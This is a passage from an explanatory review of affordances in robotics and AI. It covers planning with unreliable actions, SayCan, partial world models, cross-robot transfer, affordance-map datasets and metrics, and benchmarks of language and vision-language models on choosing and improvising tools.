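The robot can try to move one square up, down, left or right. An ordinary move works nine times in ten, and otherwise the robot stays put. A raised sill separates B and C, and the robot gets over it only four times in ten. Walls run around the outside.

In an ordinary move, the robot should reach the intended square with probability 1 but does so with probability 0.9, and it should stay in its present square with probability 0 but does so with probability 0.1. The mismatch is therefore ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. For the sill it is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. For a move into an outer wall, the mismatch is 1 because the robot never reaches the intended square.

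The six squares and four moves make 24 pairs of state and action. A tolerance of 0.7 removes the 10 pairs whose moves run into walls and leaves 14. A tolerance of 0.25 also removes the two moves over the sill and leaves 12. A tolerance of 0.05 removes all 24 pairs, because even ordinary moves fail too often to meet it.

Removing the wall moves does not increase the number of tries the robot needs, but removing the sill does. The robot needs on average 1/0.9 + 1/0.4 ≈ 3.6 tries to get from A to C over the sill, and 4/0.9 ≈ 4.4 tries to go round by the bottom row, which is the route a planner will take if it has ruled out the sill.

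It may still be sensible to rule out crossing the sill when the robot has little data. If the robot has tried twice, there is a 16 per cent chance that both tries succeeded and it will estimate that crossing always works, and a 36 per cent chance that both failed and it will estimate that crossing is impossible. A planner searches for the route with the best estimated outcome, so in a large world it will tend to pick moves whose estimates happen to be too high. Limiting the planner to reliable moves leaves fewer chances for such mistakes.

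Khetarpal and colleagues prove results of both kinds. If an agent plans as though its intents always came true, the loss in total reward is at most

2εγ*R* / (1 − γ)²

where *R* is the largest reward for one step and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The guarantee is weak unless ε is tiny. With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, an ε of 0.1 allows a loss of 18, although the most that any agent could collect is 10. With ε at 0.01 the limit is 1.8, which does say something. A second theorem covers an agent that estimates its model from limited data. The error from having too little data shrinks as the data grow, and it is smaller when the affordance set contains fewer pairs and so allows fewer possible plans.

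Their experiments fit this account. On grids from 7 to 25 squares across, restricting the options made planning much faster, especially when the grid was more than about 15 squares across. In a 19-by-19 maze where moves were more reliable in some places than in others, the agent learned from between 25 and 200 short random walks. An intermediate tolerance produced the best plans, and larger affordance sets worked better as the amount of data increased.

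They also trained a neural network to learn which moves would achieve an intent in a box with an impassable wall down the middle. A second network learned to predict the results of only those moves. They then tested these restricted models and ordinary ones on longer moves than any in training. When the move was away from the wall, all five restricted models made reasonable predictions, but only one of five ordinary models did. When the move was towards the wall, the ordinary models could predict that the agent would pass through it. The restricted system did not need to predict the result because its first network had already ruled out the move.

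The worlds in these experiments were very simple, and the researchers supplied the intents in all of them. This raises the problem of effect equivalence again, because something has to determine which outcomes are worth distinguishing. Still, the theory supports a fairly precise reason for representing affordances: an agent with limited time and experience plans better when it leaves out most of what it can't reliably do.

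### SayCan

A language model can supply many of the outcomes worth pursuing for a household robot. If asked how to deal with a spilled drink, it will readily suggest a sponge or a vacuum cleaner. But it may lack information about whether the robot can use a vacuum cleaner or whether a sponge is within reach.

SayCan, which Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google presented in 2022, combines a language model's suggestions with a *value function*, a learned estimate of how well an agent will do from a given state. The robot had several hundred trained skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The value function was trained with a reward of 1 if the skill succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the value is roughly the probability that the skill will work from the robot's current state. In *Cross-Embodied Affordance Transfer through Learning Affordance Equivalences*, Aktas, Nagai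 and colleagues (2024) class SayCan with work that takes existing affordances and grounds them in a robot's own experience as a separate step.

At each step, SayCan gives every skill two scores. The language model estimates how likely the skill's description is to be the next step in carrying out the instruction, and the value function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed. SayCan multiplies the two scores, runs the skill with the highest product, and adds it to the list of steps so far. It repeats this process until the most likely next step is "done".

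Suppose that someone says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and the robot is at the other end of the kitchen from the sponge. The numbers here are invented:

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Pick up the drink can | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Go to the bin | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

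The language model gives its highest score to "pick up the sponge", but there is no sponge there to pick up. The value function gives its highest score to "go to the bin", which is easy but doesn't help. When the two scores are multiplied, "find a sponge" ranks first. Once the robot is in front of the sponge, the value of picking it up might rise to 0.85, and that becomes the next step.

Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84 per cent of them and completed 74 per cent. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 per cent. When they removed the value functions and chose the skill the language model scored highest at each step, the proportion of suitable plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67 per cent.

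Language models have improved greatly since 2022, so the absolute figures are dated, and the gap of 17 percentage points is more informative. A better language model would probably close some of that gap by predicting that the robot has to find the sponge first, but it cannot learn from text where the sponge is or how well this gripper holds wet foam. For that it would need camera images and some data on the robot's own successes and failures.

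SayCan's two components correspond closely to function and affordance. The language model supplies the knowledge that sponges are for wiping up, and the value function estimates whether this robot can pick one up from here; neither would be much use alone. SayCan can only select from skills it already has, so it could not choose a folded towel as a substitute if none of its skills involved towels. It also scores one step at a time, so it may give a high score to a step that makes a later one impossible, such as putting the sponge out of reach.

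### Partial world models

A planner that looks several steps ahead needs to predict what each step will lead to. A system that does this is a *world model*, and one that covers only some states and actions is a *partial* world model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2020 theory to robots that have many tasks. An intent now covers a whole movement, such as picking up an orange block, and an affordance counts as robust if it achieves its intent in all but a small share of tasks. For example, picking up an uncovered block is useful for both building a tower and tidying the table, while putting one block inside another is possible only when there is a hollow block.

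They prove that an agent with a fixed policy that is good enough at such tasks must already have a partial world model somewhere in that policy, and that an observer could extract it from the agent's choices. The typical error in the extracted probabilities is

½ √((1 + ζ) / (*n*(1 − ζ)))

where *n* is the number of steps in the longest tasks that the agent handles well, and ζ is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. If the agent comes within 0.1 of the best possible rate on tasks of 25 steps, the error is about 0.11. On tasks of 100 steps it is about 0.055. This is an interesting result for the distinction between explicit and implicit representations, because it means that a sufficiently capable agent can't do without this knowledge, even if nobody wrote it down. But it concerns only very competent agents, and only the actions that they can reliably carry out.

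The other theorem is about search. Suppose a robot has 40 possible actions and only one sequence of five will complete the task. Blind search would need about 40⁵, or 102 million, tries on average. If only five actions are worth considering at each step, the search needs about 5⁵, or 3,125. But the short list may leave out an action the task requires, in which case the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the omitted actions a small probability, and show that a program can adjust that probability as it goes with a modest increase in the number of tries. In this example the number rises by a factor of at most about 35, which leaves the search more than 900 times faster than a blind one.

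The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A language model listed the possible actions, following written guidance (for example, that a block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it), and predicted the result of each one. The program could run at most four simulated searches before it acted. With three blocks, it never found a successful plan when it searched over all actions, but when it searched over the listed actions it found one after 2.75 simulations on average and completed the task in five steps. With a perfect list of possible actions, it needed two steps.

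The results support the theory, but each averages only four runs, and with seven blocks the scores varied so much between runs that the advantage is uncertain. Getting the affordances from the language model did not reduce the number of calls to it, because the program needed calls for the affordances as well as the predictions, whereas the perfect list of affordances reduced the calls from about 43 to 16. In another test, Khetarpal and colleagues used a perfect simulator for the predictions but deliberately put errors in the list of affordances, and the search failed badly. Mistakes about what is possible can therefore matter more than mistakes about what will happen, at least when there is little time to search.

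### Transfer between robots

The knowledge in an action-effect model belongs to the robot that collected it, and it would be very expensive for every new robot to start again. Aktas and colleagues add the agent to Şahin's triple, so that an affordance becomes

(effect, (agent, (object, action)))

One neural network was trained with separate channels for an object's depth image, the effect, and each robot's movements. It converts each channel into a list of numbers and blends the lists using random weights, so the network must learn to reconstruct any missing channel from the blend. For instance, given an object and an effect, it can produce each robot's movement.

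In one simulated test, two robot arms pushed cuboids, cylinders, spheres and a cone. After training on both robots' pushes of a set of objects, the network received data from one robot's single push of a new object and had to predict the effect of the other robot's push. It succeeded with the cone after training on all the other objects, but failed with a sphere after training only on a cuboid and a cylinder, and with a cone after training only on a sphere. The network could transfer information about a new object between robots only if the object behaved in a way that both robots had already produced in training.

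Training on more objects didn't always help. After training on the full set, which included cylinders that roll in some directions but not others, the network no longer predicted that a cone pushed in one direction would behave the same way in the others. This change seems reasonable, since one push is weak evidence about other directions.

Another test involved grasping with two grippers. Both could hold the small objects, but only one could hold the large ones. When the network received only the weaker gripper's movement, it could not predict whether the object would rise, because the movement was the same for small and large objects. The method also requires all the robots to perform the same tasks first, and adding another robot means retraining the whole network.

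Yaseen and colleagues, whose network receives 21 numbers that describe the robot, found that how well a model transfers between grippers can depend on which one it was trained on. They trained one model with a gripper that opens to 140 millimetres and another with one that opens to 85, then tested each model on the other gripper. The score was the overlap between the points the model marked and the correct points, as a share of all the points in either set. For ordinary grasps the two models did about equally well, at 41 and 43 per cent. For wrapping the gripper around an object, the model trained on the wide gripper scored 63 per cent and the model trained on the narrow one scored 27.

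This is mostly because the grippers differ in width. A coffee can 102 millimetres across is too wide for the narrow gripper, so every attempt to wrap around it failed and the training data recorded the grasp as impossible. The wide gripper's data includes successful grasps of the can, so a model trained on it only needs to learn which of those grasps the narrow gripper can't make. The narrow gripper's model was nearly always right about the points it marked, but it missed about three quarters of the points that the wide gripper could use.

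Giving the network 21 numbers describing the robot's body improved the overall score by only 1.18 percentage points. Most of those numbers were the same for both robots, which shared an arm. Finding out whether the description is useful would take tests on robots with more varied bodies.

Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, argue that robot learning needs such variety. Engineers often work out by hand which movement of one robot corresponds to which movement of another. Ai and colleagues accept that this brings quick gains but think its assumptions limit how far knowledge can spread. They would rather train on more and more kinds of body and let the system find its own representations. That seems reasonable, but the gripper experiment suggests that the robots must include some that can do what the others cannot, because even a hundred robots with narrow grippers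 would provide no examples of a coffee can being held.

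## Predicting affordances from images and 3D shapes

Montesano's robot had to tap a ball to learn about balls. Computer-vision researchers have tried to avoid physical interaction by training neural networks to predict, from a picture or 3D shape, where an action would work. The network takes the picture or shape and an action word, and produces an *affordance map*, which scores each pixel or point by how well it supports the action.

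Given a photograph of a kitchen knife on a chopping board and the word "hold", a good map has scores near 1 along the handle and near 0 everywhere else. If the word changes to "cut with", the high scores should move to the blade. The photograph and the object's category are the same in both cases, so recognizing the knife is not enough. Researchers call this task *affordance grounding* because it links a word to a location.

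### Where the labels come from

A network learns the task from examples in which the right places are marked. The most direct way to get the examples is to have people mark the places. The University of Maryland's *RGB-D Part Affordance Dataset*, introduced by Austin Myers and colleagues in 2015, covers 105 kitchen, workshop and garden tools. Each part of a tool is labeled with its most likely action out of seven, such as grasping, scooping or pounding, and has a ranking of the other actions it supports.

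For *3D AffordanceNet*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2021) had 42 annotators choose which actions a 3D shape supported and mark at least three points for each action. Software then spread each mark to neighbouring points, giving lower scores to those further away. The resulting regions often cut across an object's named parts. On a mug, for example, the areas for pouring, containing and wrapping a hand around did not match any of the parts that an earlier dataset had defined.

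In *Learning to Label Affordances from Simulated and Real Data*, Lüddecke and Wörgötter (2017) started with photographs in which people had already named the parts of objects, and wrote a table that converts part names into 15 actions. Every knob affords a pinching pull, and every "top" scores 1 for putting things on it and 0.5 for sitting. The table saves a great deal of work, but the labels depend only on part names, so a jammed knob gets the same label as a working one.

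Marking affordances in whole rooms is harder because the parts that matter are small. *SceneFun3D* (Delitzas, Takmaz and colleagues, 2024) uses laser scans because ordinary depth cameras tend to blur light switches and drawer knobs. Annotators marked the parts that people operate and described tasks that involve each part.

Pictures and videos of people using things are another source of labels, because they show where people put their hands. EPIC-Aff, a set drawn from kitchen videos, has 38,876 images. But the hand often hides the surface it is touching, and the camera usually sees only one side of the object. Footage also shows only the uses that were filmed, so a tree stump would get a "sit on" label only if someone was filmed sitting on it.

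The best-known dataset of this kind, AGD20K, consists of still photographs. *Learning Affordance Grounding from Exocentric Images* (Luo, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. It contains 20,061 photographs of people using objects and 3,755 of objects on their own. Each training photograph is labelled with an action but not with the part of the image the action refers to. For the test photographs, annotators placed dots on the objects, more densely where people interact with them most, and software turned the dots into heatmaps.

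Most recently, researchers have had AI models write the labels. *Affogato* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses three models in sequence. The first is a *vision-language model*, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. Given images of a 3D object from several sides, it writes five requests, such as to point to the handle that opens a door. The second model points to a pixel in each view, and the third expands that pixel into a region. Software then projects the regions onto the object and gives the highest scores to places marked in several views.

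Ten people checked a sample of 5,000 of these maps and accepted 84.8 per cent. The errors included maps that covered only part of the right region or merged a chair's seat with its back. An early version of the system generated a request to point to where you would sit on a hat stand, apparently because it relied on shape alone. Requests improved when the first model had to name the object before writing them. This suggests that much of the system's knowledge of function comes from category names, so it would probably be less reliable on an object with no familiar name.

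*AffordAny* (2026) also relies on automatic labels and acknowledges that they contain unchecked noise. Of its 7,398 objects, 2,064 ended up with no usable parts, and the pipeline could not distinguish objects without separate parts from its own failures.

| Dataset | Contents | Actions | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland tools (2015) | 105 tools | 7 | People |
| 3D AffordanceNet (2021) | 22,949 shapes of 23 object types | 18 | People, spread from a few points by software |
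| AGD20K (2022) | 23,816 photographs of 50 object types | 36 | One action word per photograph, with maps by people for testing |
| SceneFun3D (2024) | 14,867 marked parts in 710 rooms | 9 | People |
| Affogato-750K (2025) | 750,520 maps on 150,104 objects | Over 350 | AI models, with a test set that people checked |

### Scoring a map

In this example, the picture of the knife is divided into a strip of ten squares to compare a predicted map with human marks. The handle is in the first four squares, which people have marked for "hold", and the bottom row shows a network's scores.

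| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Predicted score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Intersection over union* (IoU) is the overlap score that Yaseen and colleagues used for grippers. It requires a threshold, and at 0.4 the network has selected squares 1 to 5. Four squares are in both sets and five are in at least one, so the IoU is 4/5, or 80 per cent. Studies of 3D shapes often average the IoU over every threshold from 0 to 0.99, which gives about 66 per cent here. The average is lower because the network did not give square 4 a very high score and gave squares 5 and 6 scores above zero.

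*Normalised scanpath saliency*, or NSS, needs no threshold for the prediction. It measures how far the marked squares stand out from the rest of the predicted map:

NSS = (average score in the marked squares − average score overall) / standard deviation of all the scores

For the knife, the NSS is (0.8 − 0.4)/0.37, or about 1.08. If the network had put the same scores on the blade end instead, the NSS would be −1.08. A score of zero means the map is no better than chance.

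NSS has no fixed maximum. A perfect map of this knife would score 1.22, but if the handle filled only a tenth of the picture, a perfect map would score 3. NSS is therefore useful for ranking methods on the same photographs, but it is not a percentage.

### From fixed lists to any phrase

Early methods learned a fixed list of actions. Myers's thesis, *From Form to Function*, started from the hypothesis that a part's geometry is closely related to its affordance, because geometry governs how the part can interact with other things. It trained several kinds of classifier, including neural networks, on depth-camera data.

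Lüddecke and Wörgötter built a network that took a photograph and produced a map for each of 15 actions. Its best average intersection over union (IoU) on real photographs was about 30 per cent. They also generated artificial kitchens and living rooms, where a program could label every surface exactly. A network trained only on these scenes reached 83 per cent on similar scenes but 13 per cent on photographs, so exact labels did little to make up for the difference between artificial scenes and real ones. A network of this type also has no output for an action missing from its list, so it cannot produce a map for "peel" if that action was left out.

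Luo and colleagues wanted to train a network without marking regions in the images. People hold a badminton racket in different places, so the network compares many photographs of people performing the same action and separates what the photographs share from individual habits. It also trains on photographs of the object alone, learning to represent them similarly to the photographs with people. After training, it receives only a photograph of an object and an action word, and produces a map of the parts of the photograph that contribute most to its score for that word.

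This works less well when one photograph shows several actions. Someone cutting with a knife is also holding it. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models*, found that 31.7 per cent of the photographs of people in AGD20K appear under more than one action. Methods that learned from these photographs often gave the same map for "hold" and "cut with", which the task is supposed to distinguish.

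Large pretrained models made it possible to use far fewer marked examples. CLIP learned from pictures and their captions to turn both images and phrases into lists of numbers that a program can compare. *Informative Text-Image Alignment for Visual Affordance Learning with Foundation Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Gen Li and colleagues that uses CLIP to turn the action word into a list of numbers and another pretrained network to turn each patch of the photograph into its own list. The map shows how closely each patch matches the word. Li's team needed only 50 marked photographs to train the method.

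TokAG, the system that Lee, Lei and colleagues built in 2026, needs none. It is *open-vocabulary*, which means that it accepts any phrase. For example, it prompts a vision-language model to state in one sentence which part of a knife people use for cutting. As the model generates each word, it draws more heavily on some patches of the photograph than on others. Another program outlines the knife, and TokAG discards everything outside the outline. It then finds the word for which the model drew most heavily on the knife, and uses that word's pattern of patches as the map.

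The chosen word is sometimes "blade" or "handle", but it has no relevant meaning (for example, "a") in 46 per cent of cases with the smaller model and 38 per cent with the larger one. Lee, Lei and colleagues think the model is already attending to the part when it writes "a" because it is about to name that part.

Asking the model to draw a box round the right part worked much worse than reading its internal activity (NSS 1.09 against 1.51). This is a fairly clear case of an implicit representation, since the model's activity contained better information about where to cut than its answers did.

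### Unseen objects and unseen words

The usual test on AGD20K pairs familiar actions with unfamiliar objects. For example, a network might train on holding a badminton racket and be tested on holding an axe. Scores have risen steadily since 2022. By 2025, WonJun Moon and colleagues had the best result among methods that learned only from photographs labeled with action words. The highest score in the table is from Espresso-2D, a network that Lee, Park and colleagues trained first on the Affogato maps and then on marked photographs from AGD20K.

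| Method | Training for this task | NSS on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues (2022) | Photographs with action words | 0.83 |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | 50 marked photographs | 1.50 |
| Moon and colleagues (2025) | Photographs with action words | 1.37 |
| TokAG (2026), smaller and larger model | None | 1.51 and 1.55 |
| Espresso-2D (2025) | Affogato maps, then marked photographs | 1.65 |

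Lee, Park and colleagues tested whether Espresso-2D did well only because the Affogato set included the test objects. When they removed everything that might belong to the test categories and retrained the network, its score fell only to 1.63. But when they trained it without any AGD20K photographs, it scored 1.02. Some of the gap probably comes from learning how AGD20K's annotators draw their maps, which is useful for the benchmark but less so for a robot.

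TokAG failed on 77 of 540 test photographs, and in 48 of those it had chosen the wrong word to read from. Lettering and logos sometimes caused errors too, as when it highlighted the maker's name on a drum. On a sample of 500 images from the kitchen videos, its NSS was 0.93, well above an older method's 0.41. Still, the score suggests that cluttered scenes are harder than tidy photographs of single objects.

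Results on 3D shapes are weaker. On LASO, a benchmark that pairs shapes with written questions, Espresso-3D had an average IoU of 21 per cent on unseen combinations of object and action, compared with 19 per cent when trained without the Affogato data. The variety of the training objects seems to matter a lot. A network trained on everyday objects scored 18 per cent on furniture, while one trained on furniture scored 5 per cent on everyday objects.

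New action words are a harder test than new objects. Zhang and Yeh (2026), in *Zero-shot 2D Grounding with Novel Affordance Types*, divided the actions in AGD20K so that none of the test words appeared in training. On this split, Li's method had an IoU of 11 per cent and an NSS of 0.80, compared with an NSS of 1.50 on new objects. The comparison is rough because the test photographs were different. Zhang and Yeh plausibly attribute the drop to the way Li's method adjusts part of its text input during training, which fits that input too closely to the training words.

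Their own system finds the object in the photograph that matches the action word, cuts it into patches, and scores each patch against the word. It reached 21 per cent with no training and 23 per cent with a little. They also found that GPT-5.2 could not reliably draw a box round the right region, though OpenAI has since released stronger models that may be able to. *AffordAny* reports that other systems' maps often became diffuse when it paraphrased the instruction.

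### What a map leaves out

An affordance map shows where on an object a network predicts each affordance. A person looking at the map for "hold" can see that the network has marked the blade. The map doesn't show why the network marked it or include several other facts that a robot would need.

Deng and colleagues asked annotators where their own palm would go, and Lüddecke and Wörgötter state that they judged affordances from a human's perspective. The labels in SceneFun3D, such as "hook pull" and "tip push", also describe what fingers do. Unlike the gripper network of Yaseen and colleagues, none of these systems takes a description of the user's body as input, so each predicts the same map for an adult, a toddler and a two-fingered gripper.

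A map also shows where to act but not how. High scores on a knife's blade do not specify that a robot should turn the edge downwards or move it back and forth. Delitzas and colleagues tried to add some of this information by having annotators record how each part moves, including whether it slides or turns and along which axis. Their network scored 26.6 out of 100 for finding the parts, 23.8 when it also had to identify the type of motion, and 9.8 when the direction had to be right to within 15 degrees. So when the network found a part, it could usually tell whether the part slides or turns, but it was poor at identifying the direction.

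That record still lacks force and timing, which Lee, Park and colleagues name as open problems. Some actions also involve two places at once, but TokAG relies on a single word to locate the whole action. Pouring from a jug uses the handle and the spout, and opening a jar takes one hand on the jar and another on the lid. Even when the map is correct, the robot may be unable to reach the spot or carry out the movement. Song, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, conclude that affordance predictions generally need separate planning and control to be useful.

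The inputs to these networks mostly lack information about weight and material. The 3D networks receive only the positions of points, so they can't distinguish rubber from oak any better than GRUFF could. A photograph gives some evidence of material, but it doesn't show whether a pan is too heavy to lift. The benchmarks rarely expose this gap, because most knives are steel and a network that recognises a knife can get the right answer without information about its material. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AFFORDANCE20Q*, criticise tests that reveal what the object is for the same reason.

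These benchmarks also don't test whether a system can tell that an object is broken. Luo and colleagues assigned action words to photographs by object type, so a knife with a snapped blade would still count as something to cut with. Their NSS metric rescales every map before comparing it, so a faint map and a bold one with the same pattern get the same score. A blank map, which would be the right answer for a knife with no blade, has a standard deviation of zero and gets no score. 3D AffordanceNet handles this better, because annotators could decide that a particular shape did not support an action, and a network can learn to give low scores everywhere. But its shapes come from a library of digital designs, which presumably includes few broken objects.

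A map for "press" can highlight every switch in a room without showing what each one controls. Delitzas and colleagues separately tested whether systems could find the right part from an instruction such as turning on the ceiling light. A system they adapted to small parts scored 17.5 out of 100, and the version that looked for whole objects scored 0. These are baselines from 2024, and newer models would probably be better at matching an instruction to a likely switch. But when two identical switches are side by side, their shape does not show which one controls the ceiling light, and a robot may have to press one to find out.

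## What language and vision-language models know about function

A photograph of a sponge doesn't show that it is for wiping up spills, but people often write about such uses. A *language model*, a neural network that learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text, might therefore learn what objects are for from text alone. It seems less likely to learn what else objects can be used for, since hardly anyone has written about drying their feet with a shirt.

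### What text alone can teach

Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, doubted that text could teach what objects can be used for. Their main target was Latent Semantic Analysis, a program that represents each word as a few hundred numbers calculated from the articles it appears in, so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. Its designers had suggested that people might infer most of what words refer to from experience with words alone. Glenberg and Robertson compared the program to a traveller who lands in a foreign country with only a dictionary in the local language, where every definition leads to more words the traveller can't read.

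They then tested the program against students, using 18 short stories, each with three possible endings. In one story, Mike is freezing in a brisk wind and can't afford a scarf, so he buys a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski mask to cover his face. A ski mask is the usual choice, a newspaper would work and a matchbook wouldn't. The program's average similarity score between an object and its purpose in the story was 0.06 for both the workable and unworkable objects, and 0.25 for the usual ones. The students rated each ending from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). Students who gave these ratings before any others averaged 6.1 for the usual objects, 4.3 for the workable ones and 1.3 for the unworkable ones.

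A matchbook may simply be a sillier purchase than a newspaper, so a second experiment used each object in both a sensible and an odd version of the same story. Kate is cleaning her kitchen. She either gets down on her hands and knees to scrape beer stains off a floor tile or a ceiling tile, or pokes a broom into the air to get gum off one or the other. People again found it easy to tell which versions made sense.

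Glenberg and Robertson chose sentences that the program would rate alike, so it was bound to fail. Their experiments show that this program lacked the information to tell the sentences apart, but a better program might still find that information in the same text.

Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave the 18 stories to three neural language models. Instead of comparing words, they measured how improbable each model considered the object at that point in the sentence, using the *surprisal*

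−log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the word. A word with one chance in 8 has a surprisal of 3, and a word with one chance in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. Two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, did not distinguish workable objects from unworkable ones. GPT-3 did, and gave the unworkable ones higher surprisal. It had learned from about 300 billion pieces of words, whereas BERT had learned from 3.3 billion words.

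GPT-3 still matched people poorly. Whether an object would work accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in ratings from 123 students, while GPT-3's surprisal accounted for 13 per cent. Jones and colleagues concluded that people use something beyond word statistics to judge these sentences. They thought it might be bodily experience, but it could equally be deliberate reasoning or inborn knowledge. Surprisal is also a crude measure, because it reflects how likely someone is to write a sentence as well as whether the action would succeed. Few people would write that Mike used a newspaper to keep the wind off, although it would work.

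### Asking for a substitute

Later studies tested the models directly. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, describe a 2023 experiment by Yiu and colleagues on tool substitution. One problem was how to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. The teapot is the right answer because its base can be traced, while the ruler is only associated with compasses. Adults chose correctly 96 per cent of the time, children 85 per cent, GPT-4 76 per cent and GPT-3.5 59 per cent. When asked which object goes best with the usual tool, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

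Yiu and colleagues took this as a sign that learning from text may not be enough to invent new uses. Gjerde and colleagues point out that the gap between children and adults was larger than the gap between GPT-4 and children, yet nobody concludes that children can't innovate.

Researchers wrote 20 new questions with four options each. Two options were associated with the missing tool but unsuitable, one was suitable but unrelated, and one was irrelevant. Someone without a hammer, for example, should choose a saucepan over a screwdriver. A hundred British adults answered about 86 per cent correctly. GPT-4o scored 85 per cent when prompted to evaluate each object before choosing, but 12 to 14 percentage points below people when it had to answer immediately. The associated objects seem to have misled the models, much as the full box misled Duncker's participants.

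The test is short, and anyone who realised that the associated objects were always wrong could rule out two options and get half the questions right by guessing. The models received each question separately, so they had little chance to learn this pattern, and GPT-4o scored far above half. A second experiment added five more options, which made the task harder for both people and models, but GPT-4o still did much better than chance. GPT-4o is now an old model, so text-only questions of this type are probably no longer a serious obstacle.

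Such questions name every object, so a model may be able to draw on what it has read about them. Jiang and colleagues tried to remove that advantage with a version of Twenty Questions. The model sees a list of eight actions, one of which can be done with a hidden object. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface, but not about what the object is. It then has to choose the right action.

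Random guessing would find the right action in one game out of eight. The best of the 15 models succeeded in 45.9 per cent, and people did about 20 percentage points better. Part of the problem was that the models often kept asking questions that ruled out very few actions. If all eight actions are equally likely, a question that rules out four of them provides one bit of information, and three such questions would identify the action. A simple program that had sample objects for each action, and always asked the question that narrowed the list most, won 51.2 per cent of games with an average of 4.6 questions.

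Jiang and colleagues had a language model use databases of common-sense facts to write rules for what makes an action possible, for instance that some part of the object must be both metal and pointed. Adding the relevant rules to the prompt raised the success rate of openly available models by up to 15.2 points. The 2,223 rules resemble the cup definitions of the 1980s, but a model wrote them all. This is decent evidence that an explicit representation can help a system whose knowledge is implicit, although the databases did not cover every action.

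The game is about affordances and has little to do with function. Jiang and colleagues left out anything that depends on a hidden mechanism, such as a microwave's ability to heat food, because nobody could infer it from the object's shape and material.

### Choosing tools from a picture

*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 vision-language models on just over 1,000 pictures of numbered objects. Each picture comes with a task, and the model answers with the numbers of the objects it would use, or "None" if no object shown would work. Easy questions require only identifying the usual tool for the task. Medium questions require choosing the right variety of tool, combining tools, or recognising that a tool is broken. In hard questions, the usual tool is missing and the model must find a substitute, such as a coin for a screwdriver.

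GPT-5 had the highest overall score. Five people also took the test.

| Questions | GPT-5 (%) | Weakest and strongest person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: ordinary tool for the job | 90 | 92 and 96 |
| Medium: right variety of tool | 64 | 88 and 94 |
| Medium: combination of tools | 50 | 85 and 91 |
| Medium: broken tools | 37 | 90 and 94 |
| Hard: improvised tool | 46 | 82 and 89 |
| Overall | 62 | 88 and 93 |

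GPT-5 had more trouble with broken tools than with improvisation. Questions about broken tools are a useful addition because benchmarks for affordance maps rarely include broken objects. A cracked plunger keeps its function but no longer affords clearing a drain, and a system that works from the object's name will miss this. However, the scores partly measure how willing a model is to reject all the objects. A small model called Prismatic-7B got 56 per cent on the broken-tool questions, the best result of any model, by answering "None" to almost everything.

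Zhang and colleagues also found that extra training on robot data did not help. RoboBrain-2, a general model trained further on robotic and other visual data, scored slightly below the original model at the two larger sizes. The small vision-language models inside several robot-control systems all scored under 16 per cent overall.

Some of the answers may be debatable. In the researchers' initial list, the right cup for heating milk in a microwave was the ceramic one, although the cupboard also held a glass one. They later cut the list from 1,500 cases to about 1,000, and people's high scores suggest that most of the remaining questions have clear answers.

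A second benchmark with almost the same name, PhysTool-Bench, is considerably harder. In *Beyond APIs*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 2,510 scenes, each with a task and about nine tools, of which the task needs about three. In the first test, a model lists every tool in the picture. In the second, it chooses the tools for the task and puts them in the right order. For preparing a wooden shelf, the correct answer is a handsaw, then a plane, then a vacuum cleaner. A model fails if it adds a tape measure or puts the vacuum cleaner first.

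Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the second test, with 21.0 per cent of its answers exactly right. GPT-5.2 got 10.7 per cent. Gemini's score rose to 32.1 per cent when extra tools did not count against it. It got exactly the right answer on 34.5 per cent of tasks with two tools and 0.5 per cent of tasks with six or more.

Much of that fall is to be expected because the chances of getting each step right multiply, though Ma and colleagues attribute it to weak planning over many steps. Gemini's first tool was right about 55 per cent of the time. If it had the same chance with each later tool, it would get two right 30 per cent of the time and six right under 3 per cent of the time. The actual score for long tasks is lower still, so there may be a planning problem too, but it is smaller than it looks from the raw scores.

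The human score comes from one member of the research team, who answered 100 of the questions and got 38 per cent exactly right overall and 75 per cent on questions from highly familiar subjects. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the 38 per cent is about 10 points either way, so this person's lead over Gemini is probably real. But the test partly measures specialist knowledge, since even an informed person got more than half the questions wrong. The tools come from fields such as manufacturing, electrical work and healthcare, and many people would have trouble with the order in which an electrician uses tools.

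Gemini models also helped produce the correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the combinations of tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each one and could move tools into or out of the correct set. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 may therefore partly reflect agreement with answers that Gemini models helped choose.

### Using part of an object

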